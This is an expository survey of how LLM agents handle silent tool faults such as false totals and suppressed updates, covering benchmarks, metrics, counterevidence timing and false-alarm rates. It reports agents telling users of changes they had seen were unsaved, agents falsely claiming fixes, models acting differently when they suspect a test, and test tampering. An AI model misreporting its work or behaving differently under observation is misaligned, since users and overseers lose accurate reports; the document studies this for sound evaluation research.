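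A later step can correct the error. For example, the agent tries to refund 48.00, but the payment service rejects the request because a full return requires a refund of 80.00. The agent changes the amount and the payment goes through. The final balance is correct, but the error was caught by the payment service rather than the agent.

An agent that adopts a false value can still answer correctly by chance if the true value would lead to the same answer. For example, if a customer asks whether an order qualifies for free returns and the minimum is 40.00, the answer is yes whether the total is 48.00 or 80.00.

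Such an error can still cause harm later. *Verify Before You Commit* points out that agents store their own conclusions in memory and reuse them. If the customer then asks what the order cost, the agent may answer 48.00, although the test has already recorded a success.

Testers can avoid the free-returns problem by choosing a false value that would change the answer. With a minimum of 60.00, an agent that uses 48.00 would answer no, and one that uses the true total would answer yes. It also helps to predict the exact wrong answer that the false value should produce. A refund of 48.00 then points to adoption, while a refund of 50.00 suggests another error, such as leaving out the rug.

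A refund of 80.00 doesn't show whether the agent noticed the false total and looked for a better source or was just lucky. An agent can discard a figure it doubts without mentioning it, so its silence doesn't show that it missed the error. The order of its calls offers some evidence. If the agent opens the payment record immediately after reading 48.00 and has no other reason to do so, it was probably checking the total.

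## Checking that a wrong value could have been caught

An agent that uses a false value may have ignored a warning sign, or there may have been none. If there was none, even a perfectly careful agent would have used the value, so the run shows that a tool's error can spread into the agent's answer, but not that the agent was careless.

The refund agent can catch the false total of 48.00 by checking it against the item prices if they appear beside it. If the total appears alone, the agent can catch the error only if the tester has left another source, such as the payment record, intact.

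Testers can accidentally create errors that agents cannot catch. During a pilot for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), every portfolio reference in the simulated database returned the same plausible figures, so agents could not detect their own errors. The database also ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to filter the records returned all of them. The researchers lost 51 runs to these and two other flaws.

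### Five conditions for counterevidence

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether an agent had a fair chance of catching a wrong value. It starts with a strict definition of counterevidence, which must meet five conditions. The examples here apply these conditions to the false total for order 1042.

| Condition | What it requires | What would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
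| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on this fact as the faulty result | The customer's memory of paying about 80.00 |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | The payment record for order 1024 |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | A confirmation email sent before the customer changed the order |
| Independence | The fault has not altered it to agree with the false value | An invoice that the layer has also changed to 48.00 |
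| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent knows about the task and tools, it contradicts the value | The item prices, if a voucher could explain the difference |

Something that falls short of this standard, such as the customer's memory, can still be a good reason to look for better evidence.

Testers can easily misjudge whether an agent has enough information to catch a wrong value, because they know the true value and the agent doesn't. He et al. give the example of an order whose price differs from the current catalogue price. The tester may know that the order price is false, but no rule requires the two prices to match, so the difference doesn't show that the order price is wrong.

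In this study, an agent *adopts* the false value when it treats the value as fact in a message or a tool call. This includes telling the customer the false value, even if the agent takes no other action, but excludes using the value only to check it.

### The order of events

Counterevidence is no help to an agent that reads it too late. He and colleagues therefore record three times in each run:

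- *T*_F, when the false value reaches the agent.
- *T*_E, when the agent has received everything it needs to contradict the value. If that takes two tool results, *T*_E is the arrival of the later one. If the evidence never arrives, *T*_E is infinite.
- *T*_S, when the agent first uses the fact after the fault, whether correctly or not.

A run belongs to the "before" class if *T*_E < *T*_S, to "after" if *T*_S < *T*_E < ∞, and to "never" if *T*_E = ∞. The paper's terms for these classes are "pre", "late" and "absent". The evidence may arrive in the same message as the false value, or earlier.

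The benchmark admits a case only if an agent could have seen the counterevidence in time. In symbols, if *h* is everything up to and including the false result, there must be some permitted continuation *ρ* for which

*T*_E(*h*, *ρ*) < *T*_S(*h*, *ρ*) < ∞

To prove that the agent could have caught the wrong value, the researchers have to record a continuation of the run that shows the value is wrong. The fault must stay in place, the agent must have only its normal permissions, and every input must be something the agent could have known. A run without the fault doesn't count because it contains no false value to refute. If the researchers find no example, they leave the case out but don't conclude that the fault is undetectable.

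Guaranteeing that an agent could have caught a wrong value is different from ToolBench-X's rule that every task must stay solvable. An agent may be able to finish a task without ever seeing evidence that the value is wrong. It may also be able to detect a wrong value in a task that it can't finish.

### An update that never happened

The paper's main example is an airline customer who wants to change a flight. The agent calls the update tool, and the layer blocks the change but returns `status: success`. Two runs can then go as follows:

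| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool falsely reports success (*T*_F) | The tool falsely reports success (*T*_F) |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (*T*_S) | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight (*T*_E) |
| 3 | The agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight (*T*_E) | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (*T*_S) |
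| Class | After | Before |

Both agents make the same false statement and would get the same ordinary adoption score. But the agent in run A trusted a success message it had not yet checked, while the agent in run B had already read that the flight was unchanged. If a third agent never opened the reservation, its run would fall in the "never" class.

If another update changes a reservation before the agent reads it, the agent can't tell from that reading whether the original request worked. The benchmark therefore matches requests by reservation, flights, cabin and payment method, and checks for other changes between the request and the reading.

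### What 1,191 runs showed

He and colleagues ran 120 cases, 30 for each of four fault types, in the airline and retail settings of τ-bench. Besides the suppressed update, the layer could move a return flight to a date before the outbound flight, change the category of a payment method, or swap an option on an ordered item. They tested five model configurations: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave a configuration a faulty case only after it had solved the clean version. For three of the configurations, they repeated the cases up to three times, for a total of 1,191 runs across all five. The fault took effect in all but two runs.

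The main results use only the first repetition. Each cell gives the number of runs that adopted the false value out of the runs in that class:

| Fault | Before | After | Never | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 of 149 | – | – | 100% |
| Payment category | 89 of 150 | – | – | 59% |
| Item option | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 | – | 81% |
| Suppressed update | 17 of 57 | 27 of 27 | 57 of 57 | 72% |

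(The class totals for suppressed updates follow from the published percentages.)

The return dates give the clearest evidence of carelessness. The false return date was earlier than the outbound date in the same tool result, yet every agent used it in every run. The false payment category also came with evidence against it, and agents adopted it somewhat less often.

For suppressed updates, the 72% supports the claim that agents usually believed a false report of success, but not that they usually ignored evidence against it. Of the 101 runs that adopted the false report, counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the report in only 17, afterwards in 27, and never in the other 57.

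The admission rule guarantees that those other 84 agents could have read the reservation in time. They didn't check it, which is a different fault from disregarding what a check reveals, and easier to excuse. According to the tool's description, a success message meant the change had been saved, so believing the message was reasonable, though checking would have taken only one call.

The models differed sharply in when they looked:

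| Model | Before | After | Never | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 of 30 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't show how it treats contradictory evidence. DeepSeek Flash usually did check, but in about half of the runs where it checked, it told the customer the opposite of what it had read. This failure is arguably more troubling, even though Flash's adoption rate is lower.

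Whether an agent checked also depended on small features of the interface. When the experimenters removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. The number of runs in which counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the wrong value fell from 54 to none, and the number in which the agent adopted the value rose from 76 to all 115. A tester who compares two agents with differently worded tools could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the agents. Results also varied when the same model repeated the same case, with 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs containing runs from more than one class.

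Adoption in the "after" and "never" classes is bound to be high, because an agent that uses a fact before seeing any counterevidence has only the false value to go on. The table by fault type therefore doesn't prove that early evidence prevents adoption. A paired experiment gives better evidence. When the experimenters changed the authoritative record to agree with the false report, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56 for suppressed updates, and from 22 of 25 to all 25 for item options. The contradiction had therefore protected some agents. The 100% rates also show that when a tester leaves no contradiction to find, even careful agents adopt the false value.

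When an update was suppressed, 26 of the 27 agents that found the evidence late (the "after" runs) no longer endorsed the false report at the end. Of the 17 that had the evidence first and ignored it, 14 still endorsed the report. Late correction was less common for item options, where 20 of 32 agents kept the false value to the end.

A tester has to read the transcripts closely to establish this order of events. The study's automatic labels agreed with human reviewers on the class of 66 of 70 runs. A language model given the transcripts and a description of the fault did much worse. It found the exact step of the first faulty use in 49% of the runs with adoption, and it reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs without it.

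### Checking whether a write worked

Some benchmarks already contain false reports of success that nobody meant as faults. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) use the term *phantom effect* for cases where a tool returns a success message without making the advertised change. Their clearest example is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent writes to a record, the software checks the format of the request and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but does not change the record. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader checks the request and the message rather than the record.

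Every write in MedAgentBench is thus a suppressed update, so a tester who injected more suppressed updates would have no clean run for comparison. Even in the supposedly clean condition, an agent that read a record back would find a real contradiction, and scoring its suspicion as a false alarm would penalise a correct response.

Tool descriptions can mislead in a similar way. In τ²-bench, the tool that adds mobile data is supposed to reject suspended phone lines, but the code for that check is inactive. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called it for a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB and billed $80. In AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, a car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking but repeats the requested time in its success message, which makes it look as if the time was saved. Testers who rely on a tool's description to decide what the agent should have noticed need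 to check that the tool behaves as described.

Reading a result back can let an agent recover from a wrong write. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents with out-of-date experience of a tool, many of which made their first write in the old form. Among the runs that did this, 183 of the 184 that didn't read the result back failed, while 94 of the 97 that did read it back succeeded. The agents chose whether to check, but the fact that nearly all the runs without a check failed suggests that the old form almost never worked and that the successful agents had to fix something they found.

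A single reading can still be out of date, because many online databases keep several copies of their data and a change takes time to reach them all. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* points out that an agent checking immediately after a write may read an old copy, conclude that the write failed and repeat it unnecessarily.

When a repair doesn't last, an agent can check it before any evidence of failure appears. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test write that had succeeded just before the fault returned. To score such a run fairly, the tester needs to know what the agent could have read at the time, as well as what was true at the end.

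### When the surprising value is correct

An agent could avoid adopting false values by distrusting every tool, but then it would also reject true ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use a surprising tool result when they should. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, a simulated tool returns a value chosen to differ from what the model probably remembers, such as a share price of $247.83 when the model would expect about $180 from its training data. The model should report the tool's value. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining a concept, which the model should answer without a tool.

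Each task has two steps. The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, it receives the result and must write its final answer without making any further calls. A rule-based program and two language models then label the answer, and the majority decides. The table shows six of the 19 models in the main comparison:

| Model | Used the result correctly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool on control tasks |
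|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Most failures came from not calling the tool. Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored the tool's result in more than 5.5% of the tasks that required it. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every control task but ignored almost a third of the results it was supposed to use.

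These low rates don't show that models can judge for themselves when a surprising result is right, because the finance prompt instructed them to treat the tool return as "ground truth", even if it surprised them. They could mention that a value looked odd, but only after reporting it. The same prompt would make an agent do badly in a test with false values, since the agent would have to report 48.00 as the total whatever the payment record showed.

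Excluding the Llama models, the typical model ignored 12.2% of tool results in finance but only 0.7% in cybersecurity, according to the rule-based program. Soni suggests that prices and market values the models remember compete with the tool's figures. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because the program can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, and the three raters agreed least often in finance.

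The conditions for counterevidence help explain why an agent should respond differently to the share price and the refund. A remembered price is from an earlier date, so it doesn't contradict today's price. The payment record for order 1042 is about the same order as the total, so it can contradict the total.

A tester can combine both demands in one pair of cases. In both cases, the lookup returns a total of 48.00 and item prices that add up to 80.00. In the first, the customer used a voucher, and the payment record also shows 48.00. In the second, the layer has falsified the total, and the payment record shows 80.00. An agent can reliably get both right only by reading the payment record, because always trusting the lookup leads it to refund 48.00 both times, and always trusting its own arithmetic leads it to refund 80.00 both times.

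### When the model suspects a test

A strange value may also make the model suspect that someone is testing it. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* describes an early example from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus read hundreds of pages of essays where testers had planted a sentence about the best pizza toppings. When asked about the toppings, the model answered correctly but added that the sentence might be a joke or a test of its attention.

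Agents can infer from tool results that they are in a simulation or a test. In early experiments for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents took placeholder names and sensor timestamps that started at zero as signs of a simulation. After the researchers corrected such details, the agents stopped describing their surroundings as simulated in their reports, though they may still have suspected it. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents that ran into a broken tool during an impossible task often inferred that someone was testing whether they would make up data.

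Inconsistent data can also make an agent suspect a test, which is a problem for anyone who injects it on purpose. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. Its reasons included inconsistent tool results and transcripts that looked "too clean". But real tools also produce odd results, and the model sometimes labelled real use as a test, so an agent's suspicion doesn't prove that the tester made a mistake.

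Suspecting a test can make a model act more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and 39% where it didn't. If suspicion caused that whole gap, a test that the model suspected in one run out of five would understate its unsafe rate by three percentage points. But the runs may have differed in other ways, and the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

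Google DeepMind found that Gemini behaved more ethically when it interpreted a scenario as a safety test or a trap, and less ethically when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a role in a simulation. Kissane and colleagues made their coding tests more realistic, and the judge then mistook them for real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating by tampering with tests didn't change significantly.

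None of these experiments measured whether suspicion changes how often agents adopt a false tool result. Suspicion could lower adoption if the agent takes an oddity as a trap and checks more carefully than it would in real work, or raise it if the agent blames the oddity on the test's author and carries on. In an example of this second kind of reasoning from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent considers that a strange detail "might just be a scenario-writing quirk". In an assessment of security incidents, Anthropic found that a model which said it was in a simulation explained away real tool outputs. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the context, more often recognised them as real.

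An impossible value such as "tuna" is easy to reject and may also reveal the experiment to the agent. Plausible values with consistent dates and names are safer. Testers can also search the agent's reasoning, in both clean and faulty runs, for signs that it suspects a test. If suspicion is common in both, the simulated setting is probably causing it. If suspicion rises only when the fault appears, the false value is causing it.

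## Measuring whether the agent noticed and recovered

Testers need separate measures of what the agent noticed, what it did next and how the task ended, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent noticed a fault. An agent can issue the correct refund despite missing an error, or sensibly hold the payment because it noticed a false total. Kraishan takes all three measures from the same runs, so testers can check whether agents that notice a fault are also more likely to recover from it.

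### Tasks, models and faults

The 24 tasks come from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. In each task, a user makes three to ten requests in sequence. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model, which generates reasoning text before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking; DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3; and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. All six date from 2025 or earlier.

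Each model attempted every task twice in each of five conditions, for 240 trials per model: a clean run, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a plausible wrong value. The two Claude models then repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt asking them to check their results, for a total of 1,920 trials. Half of all trials come from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the pooled results depend heavily on that model. Each fault occurred at most once per trial, and a trial stopped after 15 tool calls.

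### Five measures

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Detection | After reading the result, the agent treats it as a problem |
| Replanning | The agent's first action after the fault uses a different tool or different arguments |
| Recovery | The run ends in the same state as a clean run by the same model |
| Repetition | The agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault |
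| Extra steps | The run's steps minus the average for the model's clean runs of that task |

If the refund agent's clean runs took six and eight steps and its run with a fault took ten, the fault added three steps to the clean average of seven.

Replanning is hard to interpret. After a lookup times out, the right response is usually to repeat the identical call, which counts as not replanning. After a lookup returns a wrong value, an agent that suspects nothing moves on to its next step. If it reads 48.00 and calls `pay_refund`, it counts as having replanned because that call differs from the lookup.

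Repetition has a similar weakness, because an agent asked for the prices of three shares may need to call the same tool three times. Kraishan doesn't define the measure for clean runs, so there is no baseline to subtract. A stricter version, three calls to the same tool with identical arguments, is better evidence that an agent is stuck, and it occurred in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials with a fault.

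The table below shows the main results. The detection figure for clean runs covers only the 306 in which the examined call had succeeded.

| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Three calls in a row to one tool | Stopped at the limit | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 23.2% | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 24.8% | +0.53 |
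| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 29.3% | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 31.7% | +1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 25.9% | +0.56 |

### Subtracting false alarms

The false-alarm rate of 26.8% makes it possible to estimate how much of the 58.8% detection rate for wrong values was luck. Suppose an agent recognises a wrong value with probability *d*, and otherwise complains at the same rate as in clean runs. Then

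0.588 = *d* + 0.268(1 − *d*)

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. On this rough estimate, agents recognised fewer than half of the wrong values. The same sum for the three loud faults, which agents treated as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall, gives 0.88.

The estimate depends on a baseline that Kraishan measured at the midpoint of clean runs, whereas the wrong values typically arrived at the second step. If agents complain less early on, the true false-alarm rate at the second step is lower and *d* is higher. Some of the complaints behind the 26.8% may also be reasonable. Kraishan excluded clean calls that returned a genuine error, which agents acknowledged 90% of the time, but a successful call can still report a problem, such as a sold-out flight.

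### How many flags would be correct

In the experiment, wrong values were about as common as correct results. In real use they would be much rarer, so most of an agent's complaints would concern correct data. Let *π* be the share of results that are corrupted, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose one result in twenty is silently corrupted. Out of 1,000 results, an agent with the detection and false-alarm rates above would produce this:

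| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Correct | 255 | 695 | 950 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Only 29 of the 284 flags (about 10%) are correct. The two rates behind this figure are uncertain, and using the ends of their 95% confidence intervals gives anything from 6% to 17%. A flagged result is still twice as likely to be wrong as results overall (10% compared with 5%), and an unflagged result is wrong about 3% of the time.

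Better detection alone would do little to fix this. If the agent caught every corrupted result but kept its false-alarm rate, only 16% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the present detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8% to about 3%. At the current rate, an agent that makes seven tool calls would raise about two false alarms per task, and a person asked to review every flag would soon stop reading them.

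Models can do better when checking is the whole task. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) asked 12 models to check a colleague's medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms. If one calculation in twenty were wrong, more than half of these models' alarms would be correct. Nusrat also works out that if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from several weaker models shown only the colleague's final result would point to a real error.

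### Who decides that the agent noticed

Deciding whether an agent "treated the result as a problem" requires interpreting what it said, so Kraishan used a language model as the judge. Kraishan gave the model one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, but did not tell it whether the result was faulty.

To check the judge, one author labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels. The original scheme had three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing an anomaly but explaining it away. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the human's label was acknowledgement and the judge's was explaining away. Kraishan therefore reduced the scheme to two labels, problem or no problem. On the 92 trials that both had labelled, agreement rose to 85.9% and kappa to 0.69.

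The merger removed the 19 disagreements about explaining away, leaving 13 of the 32. The two-label measure therefore evidently counts explaining an anomaly away as detection. A refund agent that finds 48.00 odd, assumes a voucher explains it and pays 48.00 would get credit for detection, although its customer is no better off than if it had noticed nothing.

A kappa of 0.69 isn't unusually low for this kind of judgement. In Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck, two people labelling whether an agent had detected a failure reached 0.75 with each other, and the language-model judge reached 0.78 with one and 0.72 with the other. Kraishan used only one human coder, so we can't tell how far people would agree on the trials in that study. Agreement was much higher, at 0.97, when He and colleagues asked three reviewers a narrower question, whether an agent had adopted a particular false value. The reviewers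 knew which value was false and had exact rules for what counted as using it.

### Noticing without saying so

Because the judge relies on the agent's words, it misses doubts the agent doesn't state. One alternative is to look at what the agent does. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, falsified tool results in data-analysis tasks and counted a check only if the agent then made a new tool call that returned relevant evidence. A remark that a figure "may need verification" didn't count. This method detects checks the agent doesn't mention, but it can also count calls the agent made for some other reason.

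An agent can check a result and still answer incorrectly. In 1,572 runs where Tao and Yin could also falsify later results, their scoring program counted 101 in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, the check had returned only false data. Scoring such runs as either "noticed" or "not noticed" would hide the problem, which is that the agent had no correct data to check against.

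Some evidence suggests that models can register an error internally without showing it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, arithmetic problems in which they had replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell corrupted problems from clean ones. Given one of each, the probe rated the corrupted problem as more likely to be corrupted over 98% of the time.

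But the probe was nearly useless for predicting which of the corrupted problems a model would get wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it clustered at two extreme values with similar error rates. Calling the internal signal "noticing" therefore seems too generous if the word implies that the agent can act on it. The study also presented the wrong answers as the model's own earlier work, and an agent may treat a tool's output differently.

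### Comparing a run with the model's own clean runs

To measure recovery, Kraishan compares the state of the simulated services at the end of two runs. A state consists of named fields, such as an account balance or a list of bookings. If *S*ₐ is the end state of the run being scored and *S*ᵣ that of a reference run, their agreement is

*A*(*S*ₐ, *S*ᵣ) = (fields of *S*ᵣ with the same value in *S*ₐ) / (all fields of *S*ᵣ)

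A run counts as recovered only if *A* = 1. Suppose the shop's state has four fields: the order status, the amount refunded, the stock count and the open support tickets. If the agent refunds 80.00 in the reference run and 48.00 in the run with a fault, and the other three fields match, *A* is 0.75 and the run does not count as recovered.

Recovery is judged against the same model's clean run on the same task. If it were judged against the benchmark's official solution, a model that can't do the task at all would appear to fail because of the fault. But matching the clean run doesn't imply success. If the agent mistakenly refunds 30.00 in both runs, it counts as recovered, and if it gets the refund right only in the run with a fault, it doesn't. To avoid this, He and colleagues inject faults only into tasks that the model has already solved, which leaves out the tasks it finds hard.

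The models' behavior also varies between runs. Kraishan compared clean runs and found that two runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 41.7% for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 thinking model. Part of this variation is probably due to the exact comparison, which treats a field as different if a message is worded slightly differently.

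A harmless fault would therefore give a recovery rate of about 63%. The 59.6% rate for timeouts is less than four points below that baseline, well within the variation between runs. Without the second clean run, it would look as if a brief timeout made the agent fail about two tasks in five.

Scores on other benchmarks also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on programming tasks, and the share solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same setup.

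A tester can instead remove the variation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* does this with software that makes a model produce identical text whenever it gets the same input, so any difference between two runs must come from what the tester changed. But this method shows only one of the many paths the model might take in ordinary use.

### Which faults changed the outcome

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. The rates for the other three faults were within about four points of the baseline. Those faults may still have lowered recovery, since the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from 53.1% to 73.2%. The drop for renamed parameters also became statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which model made each run.

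The missing-tool result may reflect the tasks more than the agents. Kraishan states that later calls work normally after a fault, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool stays missing, agents may be unable to reach the clean end state on some tasks, because the fault removes a tool that the benchmark's own solution uses. An agent that tells the user it can't finish such a task has done the best it can but still counts as not recovering.

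Excluded trials also affect this figure. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never fired, and 111 of them were missing-tool trials. In the remaining 273 missing-tool trials, the agent tried to use the missing tool, but the baseline includes every clean run, whether or not the agent called that tool. If the 111 excluded trials had matched a clean run 63.3% of the time, the recovery rate over all 384 would be about 47%, which is 17 points below the baseline instead of 23. A fairer baseline would use only the clean runs in which the agent called the tool that the fault removes.

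Keeping the dropped trials causes the opposite problem. Tao and Yin measure task success over all runs, but checking and adoption only over runs in which the false result reached the agent. In one agent framework, success fell from 98% to 59%, although only 74% of the runs contained a false result. If the other 26% still succeeded 98% of the time, success in the affected runs was about 45%, a drop of 53 points rather than the reported 39. Testers can report both drops along with the share of runs affected, since the overall drop shows how much harm the fault does across a set of tasks, and the drop in affected runs shows how agents handle it.

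The limit of 15 calls also affected the results. Trials hit it 27% of the time, although the reference solutions needed a median of seven calls. A run that stops at the limit counts as a failure to recover, even if it was one call short of the correct state. The limit also hides some of the extra calls a fault causes, because a run that would have needed 20 calls ends at 15. Missing-tool trials hit the limit about six percentage points more often than clean runs. Even if all of those additional runs would have recovered with more calls, the recovery rate would rise only to about 46%, so the limit doesn't explain the whole drop.

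### Why wrong values barely changed the end state

Agents missed about two in five wrong values, yet their runs matched a clean run almost as often as two clean runs matched each other, because the score is based only on the environment's end state. If a customer asks what order 1042 cost and the agent gives a false total of 48.00, the database is the same as it would be after a correct answer, so the run counts as recovered. The false total changes the end state only if the agent writes it somewhere, for instance by refunding 48.00.

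The 60.4% recovery rate is therefore no evidence that agents cope well with wrong values. To measure the harm, a tester has to also score what the agent tells the user, or choose tasks in which a later action depends on the false value.

Better handling of explicit errors can also have little effect on end states. *Same Error, Different Recovery* added a layer that passes errors on to the model more clearly. This layer raised the pass rate for explicit errors on another benchmark by 10 to 14 points, but it changed end-state scores on Kraishan's 24 tasks by about one point or less. The paper's explanation is that correcting one step may not change the end state of a long task with many other chances to go wrong.

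### Whether noticing helps

Agents that treated the result as a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, and those that didn't recovered in 55.7%. This comparison could hide a benefit from noticing because it combines very different kinds of fault. Agents usually noticed a missing tool but often couldn't recover from it, and they often missed wrong values that didn't damage the end state.

Among trials with the same type of fault, agents did recover more often when they noticed the fault. Their odds of recovering were 1.51 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. When Kraishan also compared only trials by the same model, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.098), so part of the link is that models that notice more faults are also better at recovering. This comparison can't show the main benefit of noticing a wrong value, which is that the user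 gets a correct answer, because a wrong value that the agent merely reports doesn't affect recovery.

### Reasoning models

Within each pair, Kraishan matched trials with the same task, fault and repetition. The table shows the reasoning model's rate minus that of its ordinary sibling, in percentage points:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | All 450 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −6.2 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −9.3 |
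| Replanning | +4.3 | +8.7 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
| Recovery | −1.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults but changed their next action more often. Both pooled differences are statistically significant, but the difference in recovery is not. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model more with coming up with another course of action than with checking a value, and concludes that the reasoning models were not the safer choice in this study.

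There are two simpler explanations. First, a reasoning model may work through an oddity internally but not mention it to the user. If the judge saw only the agent's visible messages, such a model would score lower on detection even if it noticed just as many faults. Second, an agent that overlooks a wrong value and continues with its plan counts as replanning, so missing more silent faults would by itself raise the replanning rate. Results for each type of fault would help to separate these explanations from a real difference in behaviour.

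The evidence is also uneven across the three families, with the clearest differences in Qwen3. Claude's detection gap is no longer significant when the analysis includes all its trials with faults rather than only the matched pairs. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software never ran, so its results partly reflect a formatting problem.

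## Separating how visible a failure is from how long it lasts

Suppose a tester gives the refund agent a 503 error that clears on the next call and, in another test, a wrong total that comes back on every call. The agent gets past the error but believes the wrong total. This looks like evidence that silent failures are harder, but the wrong total also lasted longer, and even an agent that doubted it couldn't have fixed it by asking again. To find out which difference mattered, the tester has to change one at a time, which takes four conditions. For order 1042, whose true total is 80.00, they could be:

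| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | A 503 error on the first call, then 80.00 | A 410 error on every call |
| Silent | 48.00 on the first call, then 80.00 | 48.00 on every call |

Comparing two cells in the same column shows the effect of visibility, and comparing two cells in the same row shows the effect of persistence. The flawed comparison above runs diagonally, from top left to bottom right.

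Random faults can also make persistence look like skill. If the layer draws a new fault at every call, an agent that mindlessly repeats failed calls looks robust whenever the fault happens to clear, and a sensible agent looks weak whenever it recurs. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance whether a task can be solved by retrying, requires switching to an equivalent tool, or can no longer be solved. It scores only the solvable tasks, because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping at the right time.

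### How ToolMaze is built

Zhu and colleagues designed their benchmark, ToolMaze, around the four conditions. It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services, and 400 tasks that chain them together, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. Each task has a clean version and one version for each kind of fault, which makes 2,000 instances. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models.

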